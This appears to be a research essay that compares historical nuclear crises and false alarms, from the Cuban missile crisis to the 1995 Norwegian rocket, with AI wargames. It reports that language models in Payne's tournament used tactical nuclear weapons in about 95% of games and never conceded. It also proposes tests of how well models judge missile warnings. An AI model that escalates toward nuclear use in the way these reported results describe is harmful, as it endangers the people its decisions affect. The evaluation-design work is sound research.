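Khrushchev's first letter, on 26 October, vaguely offered this exchange. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) describes him dictating a second letter the next day, which also demanded that the United States withdraw from its bases in Turkey. The annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* begin with the two letters. Kennedy's advisers had to work out which offer to answer.

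That same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy did not order a reprisal. That evening he sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's report to Moscow (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962), Robert Kennedy said that if American planes began returning fire, they would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. He repeated the offer not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty and could remove them in four or five months, but could not discuss it in public. He wanted an answer the next day and called this "a request, and not an ultimatum".

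Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to dismantle the missiles. He may well have settled for the no-invasion pledge alone, before learning of the secret offer on Turkey. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), the decision to dismantle comes before the item on Dobrynin's report, but the notes are too brief to prove what Khrushchev knew when he decided.

Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the offer on Turkey a "hedged promise" and concludes that the documents do not reveal what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to back down. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later thought he might have turned to the United Nations. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), from a research project on Cold War history, says the documents show both sides blinking, because both leaders felt they were losing control of events. For decades the popular account had been Rusk's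 remark that the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow blinked.

### A concession made in secret

Only nine American officials knew about the deal on Turkey, according to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. McNamara and Rusk denied the deal to Congress, and the surviving members of the group did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. They also did not want the deal in writing. On 30 October, Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but returned a letter in which Khrushchev had mentioned it, as Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*.

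The Americans regarded the missiles in Turkey as obsolete and planned to replace them with missiles on submarines. The problem was how a trade would look. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing it would tear NATO apart, and appearances also mattered at home. At the meeting of 20 October, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had proposed giving up both the missiles in Turkey and the American naval base at Guantanamo in Cuba. President Kennedy refused to leave Guantanamo because it would suggest that the United States had been frightened into retreat, but he was willing to discuss Turkey later. He eventually agreed in secret to remove the missiles from Turkey. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) recounts how two journalists close to him then published an account of the crisis in which an unnamed official said that "Adlai wanted a Munich".

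Payne's models never made a concession, whereas both leaders in the Cuban crisis made one within two weeks. But the leaders had ways to concede that the models lacked. Khrushchev could make his withdrawal depend on a promise from Kennedy, and Kennedy could hide his side of the bargain from everyone whose opinion mattered to him. Researchers could test whether models are less willing to concede than people by adding private, conditional offers to the game and having both models and people play it.

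The Cuban settlement also gave each side an achievement to claim, which a contest over territory does not allow. Kennedy got the missiles removed, and Khrushchev got a pledge that protected his ally. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Kennedy, McNamara and Bundy did not believe the missiles realistically increased the military threat to the United States, and their concern was more political.

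### Kennedy's odds

Sorensen reported in a 1965 book, published after Kennedy's death, that Kennedy had put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) lists this figure with estimates from members of the group that advised Kennedy. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, and Dillon said that they had not thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. These men worked from much the same intelligence. Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the danger and sometimes to play it down.

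The peaceful outcome is weak evidence about whose estimate was right. The chance of avoiding war was 99% by Bundy's estimate and between 50% and 67% by Kennedy's. Someone who found the two estimates equally plausible beforehand should now consider Bundy's only about 1.5 to 2 times as likely to be correct as Kennedy's.

The Americans seem to have underestimated some of the dangers, because they did not know about the tactical weapons in Cuba or that Soviet submarines near the blockade, including B-59, carried nuclear torpedoes. Allison argues that nothing learned since has made Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war look too high, and that the planned air strike and invasion would probably have triggered a nuclear response. Hellman, relying heavily on the evidence about the submarines, estimates that a similar crisis would have a greater than 10% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war.

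Other evidence suggests the risk was lower. Both leaders were looking for a way out before any invasion began, and Pliev had orders not to fire. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* cautions that historians have an incentive to dramatise the crisis, partly because warning people about nuclear war feels responsible. A risk of several per cent seems easier to defend than either Dillon's figure or Kennedy's, but no method can establish it precisely.

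Kennedy's odds were his own estimate of the chance of war in one crisis, and that war might have stayed conventional. People sometimes treat them as a human counterpart to the rates from AI games, but those rates come from counting outcomes.

### Other wars and crises

The Cuban missile crisis was unusual because each side could have destroyed a large part of the other's population. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* surveys other cases in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons. It defines this broadly, counting any case in which a top official at a high-level meeting recommended using them or a leader raised the alert level of nuclear forces during a crisis.

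In 1951, during the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur repeatedly asked for authority to use nuclear weapons. President Truman never ordered their use. In 1953 President Eisenhower considered using them to end the war, but the two sides signed an armistice first. Although North Korea and China had no nuclear weapons, their ally the Soviet Union did, so fear of retaliation could still have played a part.

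During the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, China threatened small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, openly threatened to use nuclear weapons, and the United States sent nuclear-capable forces to the area. These moves would count as nuclear threats on an escalation ladder. But the public threats were meant to deter China, so they are poor evidence of what Eisenhower would have ordered if China had ignored them.

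Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, gave a clearer refusal during the 1973 Middle East war. Her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked her to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, an explosion meant to warn the enemy, in case one became necessary. In Payne's game, a demonstration ranks well below a tactical strike and does not count as nuclear use, so Meir refused even to prepare for a step below that threshold. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, which limits what historians can learn about her reasons. The United States also raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during the war.

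India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Bennett includes the conflict among crises in which each side might be tempted to strike first, before it lost its own weapons. Such a strike was unlikely to succeed, because neither side knew all of the other's storage and launch sites. Pakistan eventually pulled its forces back, so Kargil is another case of a nuclear-armed state accepting a setback. However, there is far less evidence of what its leaders said in private than there is for the Cuban missile crisis.

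No minutes or recordings of Russian leaders discussing nuclear use in Ukraine in 2022 are public, so outsiders do not know how seriously they considered it or what held them back. In *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, Costlow (2024) infers from Russia's interests that it might have feared bringing the United States directly into the war, damaging relations with China and India, or making a favourable settlement harder to reach. More is known about the American side. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), the political scientist Janice Gross Stein says the United States warned that it would answer a tactical nuclear strike with severe conventional force, but it is not known whether the warning made a difference.

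### Why leaders held back

The simplest explanation for restraint is fear of retaliation, and for Cuba the evidence is strong. Khrushchev gave it as a reason in a private meeting, before he had settled anything with Kennedy, and McNamara made a similar argument against the air strike. But if this fear were the whole explanation, leaders should be much less restrained against opponents without nuclear weapons. MacArthur's requests for nuclear weapons in Korea fit that prediction. Yet Truman and Eisenhower did not use them there, and Russia has not used them in Ukraine. Fear of retaliation could still explain these cases if leaders thought a powerful ally of their opponent or a third country might retaliate.

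The best evidence for a nuclear taboo would be a leader privately rejecting a nuclear option that was militarily useful and safe from retaliation, because using it would be wrong. The Cuban deliberations contain no such case. Rusk said that a sudden air strike had no support in law or morality, and Robert Kennedy worried about repeating Pearl Harbor, but both were objecting to a surprise attack with conventional bombs. The brief exchange about high explosives could mean that a nuclear strike was too repugnant to discuss, or equally that ordinary bombs seemed good enough. The Soviet notes contain no moral objection to tactical nuclear weapons, but they are so short that they could easily have left one out.

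Leaders may also hold back because a nuclear weapon would not get them what they want. Khrushchev told the Presidium that fighting would not benefit the Soviet Union, and that the future depended on their own country and not on Cuba. Costlow argues more generally that nuclear-armed states have accepted heavy losses in conventional wars because a nuclear strike would have been out of proportion to their political goals. To separate this explanation from the taboo, historians would need cases in which a leader refused to use nuclear weapons even though military planners had said they would work, because lack of a suitable purpose could not explain those refusals.

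Reputation is harder to classify because it can push leaders either way. Costlow suggests that using nuclear weapons against a weaker country could look weak. In the Cuban missile crisis, however, concern for reputation mostly made it harder to compromise. Kennedy refused to give up Guantanamo because of it. His worry was much like the one Payne suspects in the models, but he dealt with it by insisting that his concession on the missiles in Turkey stay secret.

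Fear of losing control seems to have mattered at least as much as any of these in October 1962. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can pressure an opponent by raising the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls. In the roundtable, Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott accept that accidents create risk but argue that leaders still choose how to respond to them. When the U-2 was shot down, for example, Kennedy could have treated it as a deliberate escalation and bombed the missile site that fired, but he sent his brother to negotiate. Payne's models usually reacted to accidents the opposite way, though they had no private channel like the one Kennedy used.

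In most of these cases, leaders had several reasons for the choice they made, so the outcome alone cannot show which one was decisive. Private records from before the decision are the most useful evidence, but they exist for only a few crises. Experiments can separate the reasons more cleanly, for example by removing the threat of retaliation while leaving everything else unchanged, but they cannot make players as afraid as Khrushchev was.

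### Turning the Cuban record into a test

The Cuban records contain enough detail for researchers to reconstruct what Kennedy knew each day and ask models or people to decide from the same information. They could compare reasons as well as choices, for example by checking whether a model's answer mentions McNamara's point that a strike might leave a third of the missiles intact, or proposes offering something in return for their removal.

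One obstacle is that the models' training data almost certainly includes accounts of the crisis and how it ended. A model that chose a blockade might only be repeating history, as the model playing Napoleonic France apparently did when it kept invading Russia. Changing the names and details would help, though a capable model could still recognise the crisis.

The format would also need to change, because Kennedy's options developed during the crisis instead of coming from a fixed ladder. On the first day, the blockade was mainly an addition to an air strike, and over the following days his advisers turned it into an alternative. He had nearly two weeks, a large group of experienced officials who disagreed with one another, and military staff who could test whether a plan would work. In a closer AI counterpart, a model would write its own proposals, receive objections and revise its choice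 before anything happened. Even then, the comparison would be with one president and one set of advisers, and another president might have ordered the strike.

Researchers have also been able to reconstruct mostly the American side. The American tapes run to many hours, while the published Soviet notes for 28 October, the day Khrushchev gave way, fill about a page. Even the American files have gaps. Burr and Nuti report that dozens of documents about the missiles in Turkey and Italy remain secret. According to the Wilson Center, the Russian defence ministry declassified a large set of Soviet papers on the Cuban operation in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Radchenko and Zubok, who used those papers, expect Russia's tightening political controls to reverse much of the recent progress in opening its archives.

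## False alarms and near launches by officers

Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to choose a policy in October 1962, but military officers have sometimes had only minutes to decide whether their ship or country was under attack. Five events of this kind come up often in writing on nuclear risk: the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban crisis, an American computer error in November 1979, a Soviet satellite warning in September 1983, NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995.

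The evidence is much better for the 1979 American event than for the others because the United States has declassified many documents about it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, had almost no documents on the Soviet incidents, so his *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### The captain of B-59

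Four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The crews had custody of the torpedoes, and according to Podvig, Soviet nuclear weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. Only people on board could have stopped a captain who wanted to fire.

American ships and aircraft surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, recounts the episode in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C, and men were fainting in the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. After about four hours there was a larger explosion. Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready,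 shouting that war might already have started. He then consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

Arkhipov gave a different account in a 1997 talk, which the Center for International Maritime Security has published in translation. He said the danger came after the submarine surfaced on the night of 27 October. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, turned on searchlights and fired their cannon. A captain's instructions let him use conventional weapons without orders if he came under armed attack. Arkhipov said Savitsky could have dived on instinct, and once the submarine was underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it. But the searchlights blinded Savitsky, and by the time he could see again it was clear that the shots were going past. Arkhipov did not mention the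 nuclear torpedo or his own part in the decision.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, gave a third version in an interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He said that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get below because a signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. According to a 2002 press report, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Arkhipov objected that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, had not been met.

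These accounts conflict on where the argument took place and on whether the torpedo officer received an order. Orlov was on board but not on the tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov was there, but he was angry that the story had come out and thought it was meant to discredit the navy. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo, since two more of his officers later supported that part of the story. But none of these accounts describes the crew loading it or aiming it at a ship, so the evidence doesn't support the phrase "seconds from launch".

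### The test data at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command, showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive gives the number of missiles as 1,400. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

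The attack was a simulation for testing the computers, and it had reached the live display by mistake. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was test software and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate testing site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

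*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the set procedure officers followed for such warnings, which had three levels of conference call. Duty officers at the command centres held the first. The second brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who could order steps to protect forces. The third included the president, and nobody had called one by the time of the report. In November 1979 the Pentagon's duty officers went to the second level.

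Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a top-secret memo to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers noticed that the warning satellites were working normally but showed no launches. The radars detected no submarine missiles either, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200 on their way. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

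By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. Whether nuclear forces also went on alert is disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had reason to reassure Carter, but misleading him in a secret memo about something so easy to check would have been a large risk. Brown's version is more likely to be right, although missile crews may well have heard the warning without receiving a formal order.

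A second failure the next year shows how hard it can be to stop an alert. On 3 June 1980, at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command centre decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and different centres were seeing different numbers. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer later moved to a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the night minute by minute, concludes that the alert lasted 33 minutes and finds no good reason for the higher-level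 conference.

A 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other centres by sending messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. Three days later, the fault recurred while they were trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews out again.

One of these false alarms may have nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled a night-time call reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. According to the IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), he was a minute away from phoning Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the alarm was false. Many accounts place this call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because that alarm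 came in the middle of the night and 2,200 contains only twos and zeros. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June errors had not brought the country close to nuclear war, but they did not discuss Brzezinski's call. Carter would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and by then the officers at the command centres had good reason to tell him that the warning was false.

### Petrov's report

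Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov checked for visual confirmation, decided that the alarm was false and reported this to the command centre above his. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later explained that he thought a real American attack would use far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

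Podvig's description of Soviet procedure makes it unlikely that Petrov was the last barrier to a launch. Popular accounts describe him that way, and The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching. Neither Petrov nor the centre he reported to could launch anything. The alarm would have gone to the General Staff, probably after evaluation by one or two command centres. If the General Staff accepted it, its duty officer would have set up a call that probably included the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then have sent a "preliminary command" to connect the launch system, because Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack,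 which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before leaders decided whether to retaliate.

Soviet planners felt less pressure than their American counterparts to launch before the first explosions, because their radars could not detect missiles early enough to leave much time for a decision and they expected enough of their own missiles to survive an attack.

Podvig describes how the system was supposed to work, and he relies on a thin record. Leaders could technically have ordered a launch on the warning alone, though he considers this option extremely risky for them. He notes that the threshold for sending a preliminary command was not especially high, because that command was not a launch order. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the leadership might have sent the preliminary command during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and Soviet forces would have been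 a step closer to launch. Petrov's report was probably one of several barriers to war, and a war would have required further mistakes by other people.

### Able Archer

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. National Security Archive (2013) found at least four elements that earlier exercises had not included. No screens showed incoming missiles, but Soviet intelligence had to judge over several days whether the exercise was a cover for a real attack.

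The Soviet military reacted to the Able Archer 83 exercise by putting fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs, according to Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. US intelligence records describe "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for US air forces in Europe, noticed some of the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. He later wrote that the exercise could have led to "a potentially disastrous situation", according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025).

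US intelligence reviews have disagreed about what Soviet leaders believed. A 1984 estimate listed the unusual military activity but concluded that the leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. But in 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles draws on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that the Soviet side knew Able Archer was an exercise and that it did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war.

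The aircraft alert does not settle the argument, because armed forces often take precautions against an attack they think is unlikely, and commanders in East Germany may have been more worried than the leaders in Moscow. The records the National Security Archive published in 2025 concern fear among the military leadership. Historians would need a record of political leaders discussing a strike to show that they were close to ordering one, and neither side of the dispute has produced such a record. American records have also become harder to consult. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's analysis, and the State Department later removed 15 pages about Able Archer from its official history.

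### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Its path at first looked on Russian radar like that of a missile from an American submarine. A single missile was harder to dismiss than it had been for Petrov, because an attacker might begin with one high-altitude explosion to blind the radars. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews.

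The warning went up the chain of command, but within minutes the tracking data showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) includes the event among 13 cases of near nuclear use.

The dispute is about what opening the briefcase meant. In the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, leaders used the briefcases to send the preliminary command after a conference call. Opening one was an early step, and leaders still had to agree to the command, wait for confirmation and give the launch order. Russia has not published a record of what Yeltsin and his advisers discussed, so outsiders do not know whether they considered the command. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had some reason to present himself as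 firmly in charge.

The margin might be smaller today. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking the country or its allies. Podvig thinks the actual procedure is probably still much the same, because the reasons for waiting have not changed.

### Judging a warning and choosing a strategy

Petrov had to judge whether American missiles were on their way, and within half an hour it would have been obvious whether he was right. A language model in a wargame is usually given the facts and has to choose what its state should do about them. A choice between a blockade and an air strike, for example, can't be right or wrong in the way Petrov's judgment could. Payne's models were given their opponent's action on the previous turn, but not whether it was accidental or deliberate.

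Warning officers also have independent checks. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the missile, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. Officers can also use the order in which warnings arrive. In June 1978 a computer error at one radar set off a conference call. Odom told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because that radar would have been among the last to detect one.

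Officers' main duty is to report, and even that leaves room for judgment. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. Odom (1979) writes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have called Brzezinski and Brown. The staff considered calling but held off, and the warning was false. Lewis and colleagues argue that individuals have often prevented disaster by departing from protocol in this way. In June 1980, though, officers kept following their checklists after they had stopped believing the data. The record supports some confidence in human judgment, but in the American cases satellites and radars did much to show that the warnings were false.

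Hart and Goldwater recommended that one organisation judge whether an attack is under way and another decide on the response. Most AI games give both jobs to one model. The closest human parallel is Savitsky on the submarine B-59, who had to judge whether the explosions were an attack and had a nuclear weapon aboard, though he also had other officers to argue with.

Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980, none of which was prompted by a real attack. If a system produces 100 false alarms a year and the yearly chance of a real attack is 1%, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Suppose also that the radars would detect nothing in 1% of real attacks and in 99% of false alarms. If they detect nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about one in a million.

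The same alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is 1%, an alarm has about a 1 in 28 chance of being real, or about 1 in 2,700 if radar detects nothing. These figures are illustrative and treat all alarms alike, although an alarm showing many missiles is rarer than a single doubtful detection. But they show why an officer who was right to ignore an alarm in a quiet year might be wrong to ignore it in October 1962.

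### A test for judging warnings

None of the experiments by Payne, Jensen and colleagues or Touchent measures how well a model judges a warning. A matching test would have the model act as a duty officer who has to tell the next command centre whether an alarm is real, false or still uncertain.

The model would receive ambiguous sensor data, such as a satellite report of five launches, one radar showing nothing and another out of service. It would also receive each sensor's history of false alarms. It could request data from another centre, but each request would use some of the few minutes available. It would not have the option to launch nuclear weapons, because Petrov did not have it. Researchers could vary one factor at a time, for example by adding political tension or a checklist that requires a higher-level call.

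The test would also need scenarios in which the attack is real. The warnings of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 were all false, so a model that dismissed every warning would score perfectly on them but be useless as a warning officer. Scenarios with real attacks would also expose a model that classified an alarm as false only because it recognised Petrov's story.

Researchers could then report the share of real attacks that the model calls real (*H*) and the share of false alarms that it calls real (*F*). Psychologists combine these rates into *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which measures how well someone tells real attacks from false alarms. Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose human officers recognise 90% of real attacks and wrongly accept 10% of false alarms, while a model recognises 99% and wrongly accepts 41%. Both have a *d′* of about 2.6, so the model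 tells the two apart as well as the officers do, but it is much more prone to report an attack, a difference that a single accuracy score could hide.

The human baseline should come from people who have worked in missile warning, and they should see the same data as the models under the same time limit. Like the players in any wargame, they would know that no missiles were coming. But a warning test has a correct answer for every alarm, so researchers could directly compare the mistakes of people and models.

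A second version would test officers who use AI. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* imagines that SAC's screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled whether the attack was real if nobody there knew how the system reached its conclusion. Researchers could give one group of officers the raw sensor data and another group the same data with an AI assessment that is sometimes wrong. They could then count how often each group passes on a false alarm or misses a real attack.

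## Why real close calls lack a comparison condition

Researchers have compiled lists of dozens of real crises and false alarms. One could use such a list to calculate how often leaders or officers who might have used nuclear weapons did so, and compare that rate with the 95% of games in Payne's tournament. Since 1945 the rate has been zero on every list. How much that reveals about people depends on how the researchers chose their cases and on whether those cases resemble the games.

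### What counts as a close call

The first of Bennett's two lists has 12 contexts in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. A context counts if a top official recommended nuclear use, or if a leader raised the alert level, ordered a study of nuclear use during a crisis, asked another state for help or approval, or authorised use, even temporarily. The Berlin crisis of 1948 qualifies because the American defence secretary recommended a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, and the Soviet–Chinese border clash of 1969 because a Soviet intelligence officer tried to find out how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

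The second list covers possible accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Bennett counts 13 contexts, although the printed list has 14 entries. The entries include the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, the crash of a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber in Greenland in 1968, and the Moscow coup of 1991, when the plotters took Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. One entry can contain many events, as the Cuban missile crisis alone produced twelve incidents that could have led to unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

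Petrov's alarm of September 1983 is on neither list. Bennett doesn't explain why, but it may be because the definition covers only false alerts that reached high-level leaders or caused forces to go on heightened alert, and Petrov told the command centre above his that the alarm was false. A list with this rule leaves out false alarms that an officer stops early, so it understates how often people low in the chain of command get such decisions right.

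Lewis and colleagues do include Petrov among their 13 cases, which run from 1962 to 2002. They count cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. They therefore leave out the 1961 Berlin crisis, in which they think both sides escalated as a deliberate hedge. They also leave out the 1954 siege of Dien Bien Phu, when American officials may have considered giving nuclear weapons to France. Both are on Bennett's first list. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) reaches a different total partly because it treats the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 as one case.

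Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined a longer list of 37 alleged close calls, including both political crises and technical incidents, and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents. Nuclear weapons were used in only one of them, the Second World War. The other 59 range from the Korean War to al-Qaeda's attempts to acquire a nuclear weapon. Baum and colleagues deliberately don't rate how close each incident came to war, because experts disagree. Chatham House (2022), which published the list by Lewis and colleagues, also acknowledges a great deal of debate about what counts as a near miss.

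All the lists depend on what governments have disclosed. Seven of the 14 entries on Bennett's second list are purely American and three are Soviet or Russian. None comes from China, France, India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Bennett says the American share is so large because the United States has had nuclear weapons the longest and has declassified the most documents. Historians know about the Soviet cases mainly from American intelligence and from memoirs. Lewis and colleagues warn against concluding that open countries are more accident-prone than secretive ones.

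Secrecy also affects which people a baseline describes. Bennett points out that newer nuclear-armed states have more limited warning systems than the United States and often less time to decide, and there is almost no public record of their close calls.

### How much a record of zero can rule out

Suppose that every case on a list had the same probability *p* of ending in nuclear use, and that the cases were independent. The chance that *n* cases would all end without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as ruled out if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives this test:

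*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For Bennett's 12 contexts of contemplated use, the limit is 22%. The table shows how it changes with the choice of cases.

| Cases counted, all without nuclear use | Number | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis alone | 1 | 95% |
| Bennett, nuclear-armed rivals only | 4 | 53% |
| Bennett, all contemplated use | 12 | 22% |
| Tertrais | 37 | 8% |
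| Baum and colleagues, without the Second World War | 59 | 5% |
| US missile-threat conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% |

In Payne's tournament, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of tactical nuclear use starts near 76%. If leaders in each of Bennett's 12 contexts had also had a 76% chance of using nuclear weapons, the probability of no nuclear use in any of them would have been about 1 in 27 million, so chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap.

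The cases are not fully independent, which weakens the evidence. Eisenhower or Kennedy was president in six of the 12, and two of the 12 were part of the Korean War. A cautious president lowers the risk in several cases at once. But the effective number of cases would have to fall to two before the limit rose above 76%, and 12 crises over 25 years surely provide more evidence than two independent cases would.

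A bigger problem is that the limit falls as a list gets longer, even if the extra cases were never dangerous. The last row of the table uses Senators Hart and Goldwater's count of conference calls about possible missile attacks. Most of those calls must have been routine. They lower the limit to 2%, but they provide very little evidence about what a president would do in a war.

By contrast, leaving out the cases that least resemble the games raises the upper limit on the rate of nuclear use. Payne's two states both have nuclear weapons. In most of Bennett's 12 contexts, only one side had them, or the other side's belonged to an ally. At most four had nuclear-armed states on both sides: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, the Soviet–Chinese border in 1969 and the Middle East in 1973. For those four, the limit is 53%. Cuba is the closest match, but statistically, one crisis without nuclear use rules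 out only rates above 95%, and the models' rate is only slightly higher than that.

The comparison therefore depends on which cases are alike, and scholars don't agree on that. According to *How to think about nuclear crises* (2019), they tend to treat nuclear crises as a group of events with a shared logic but disagree about what that logic is. Supporters of the "nuclear revolution" theory think nuclear weapons discourage escalation of every kind. If they are right, a dispute that never came near nuclear use is still a good example of how nuclear-armed states behave. But if crises differ more than the theory implies, including such disputes only makes people look safer.

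Counting years instead of crises avoids having to choose which crises to include, but it estimates the risk per year, not the risk per crisis. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, and by the same method this rules out annual rates above about 3.6%. At 3.6% a year, the chance of nuclear use within a decade would still be 31%. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman finds the range of possible failure rates for deterrence so wide that even an estimate to the nearest factor of ten might be useful.

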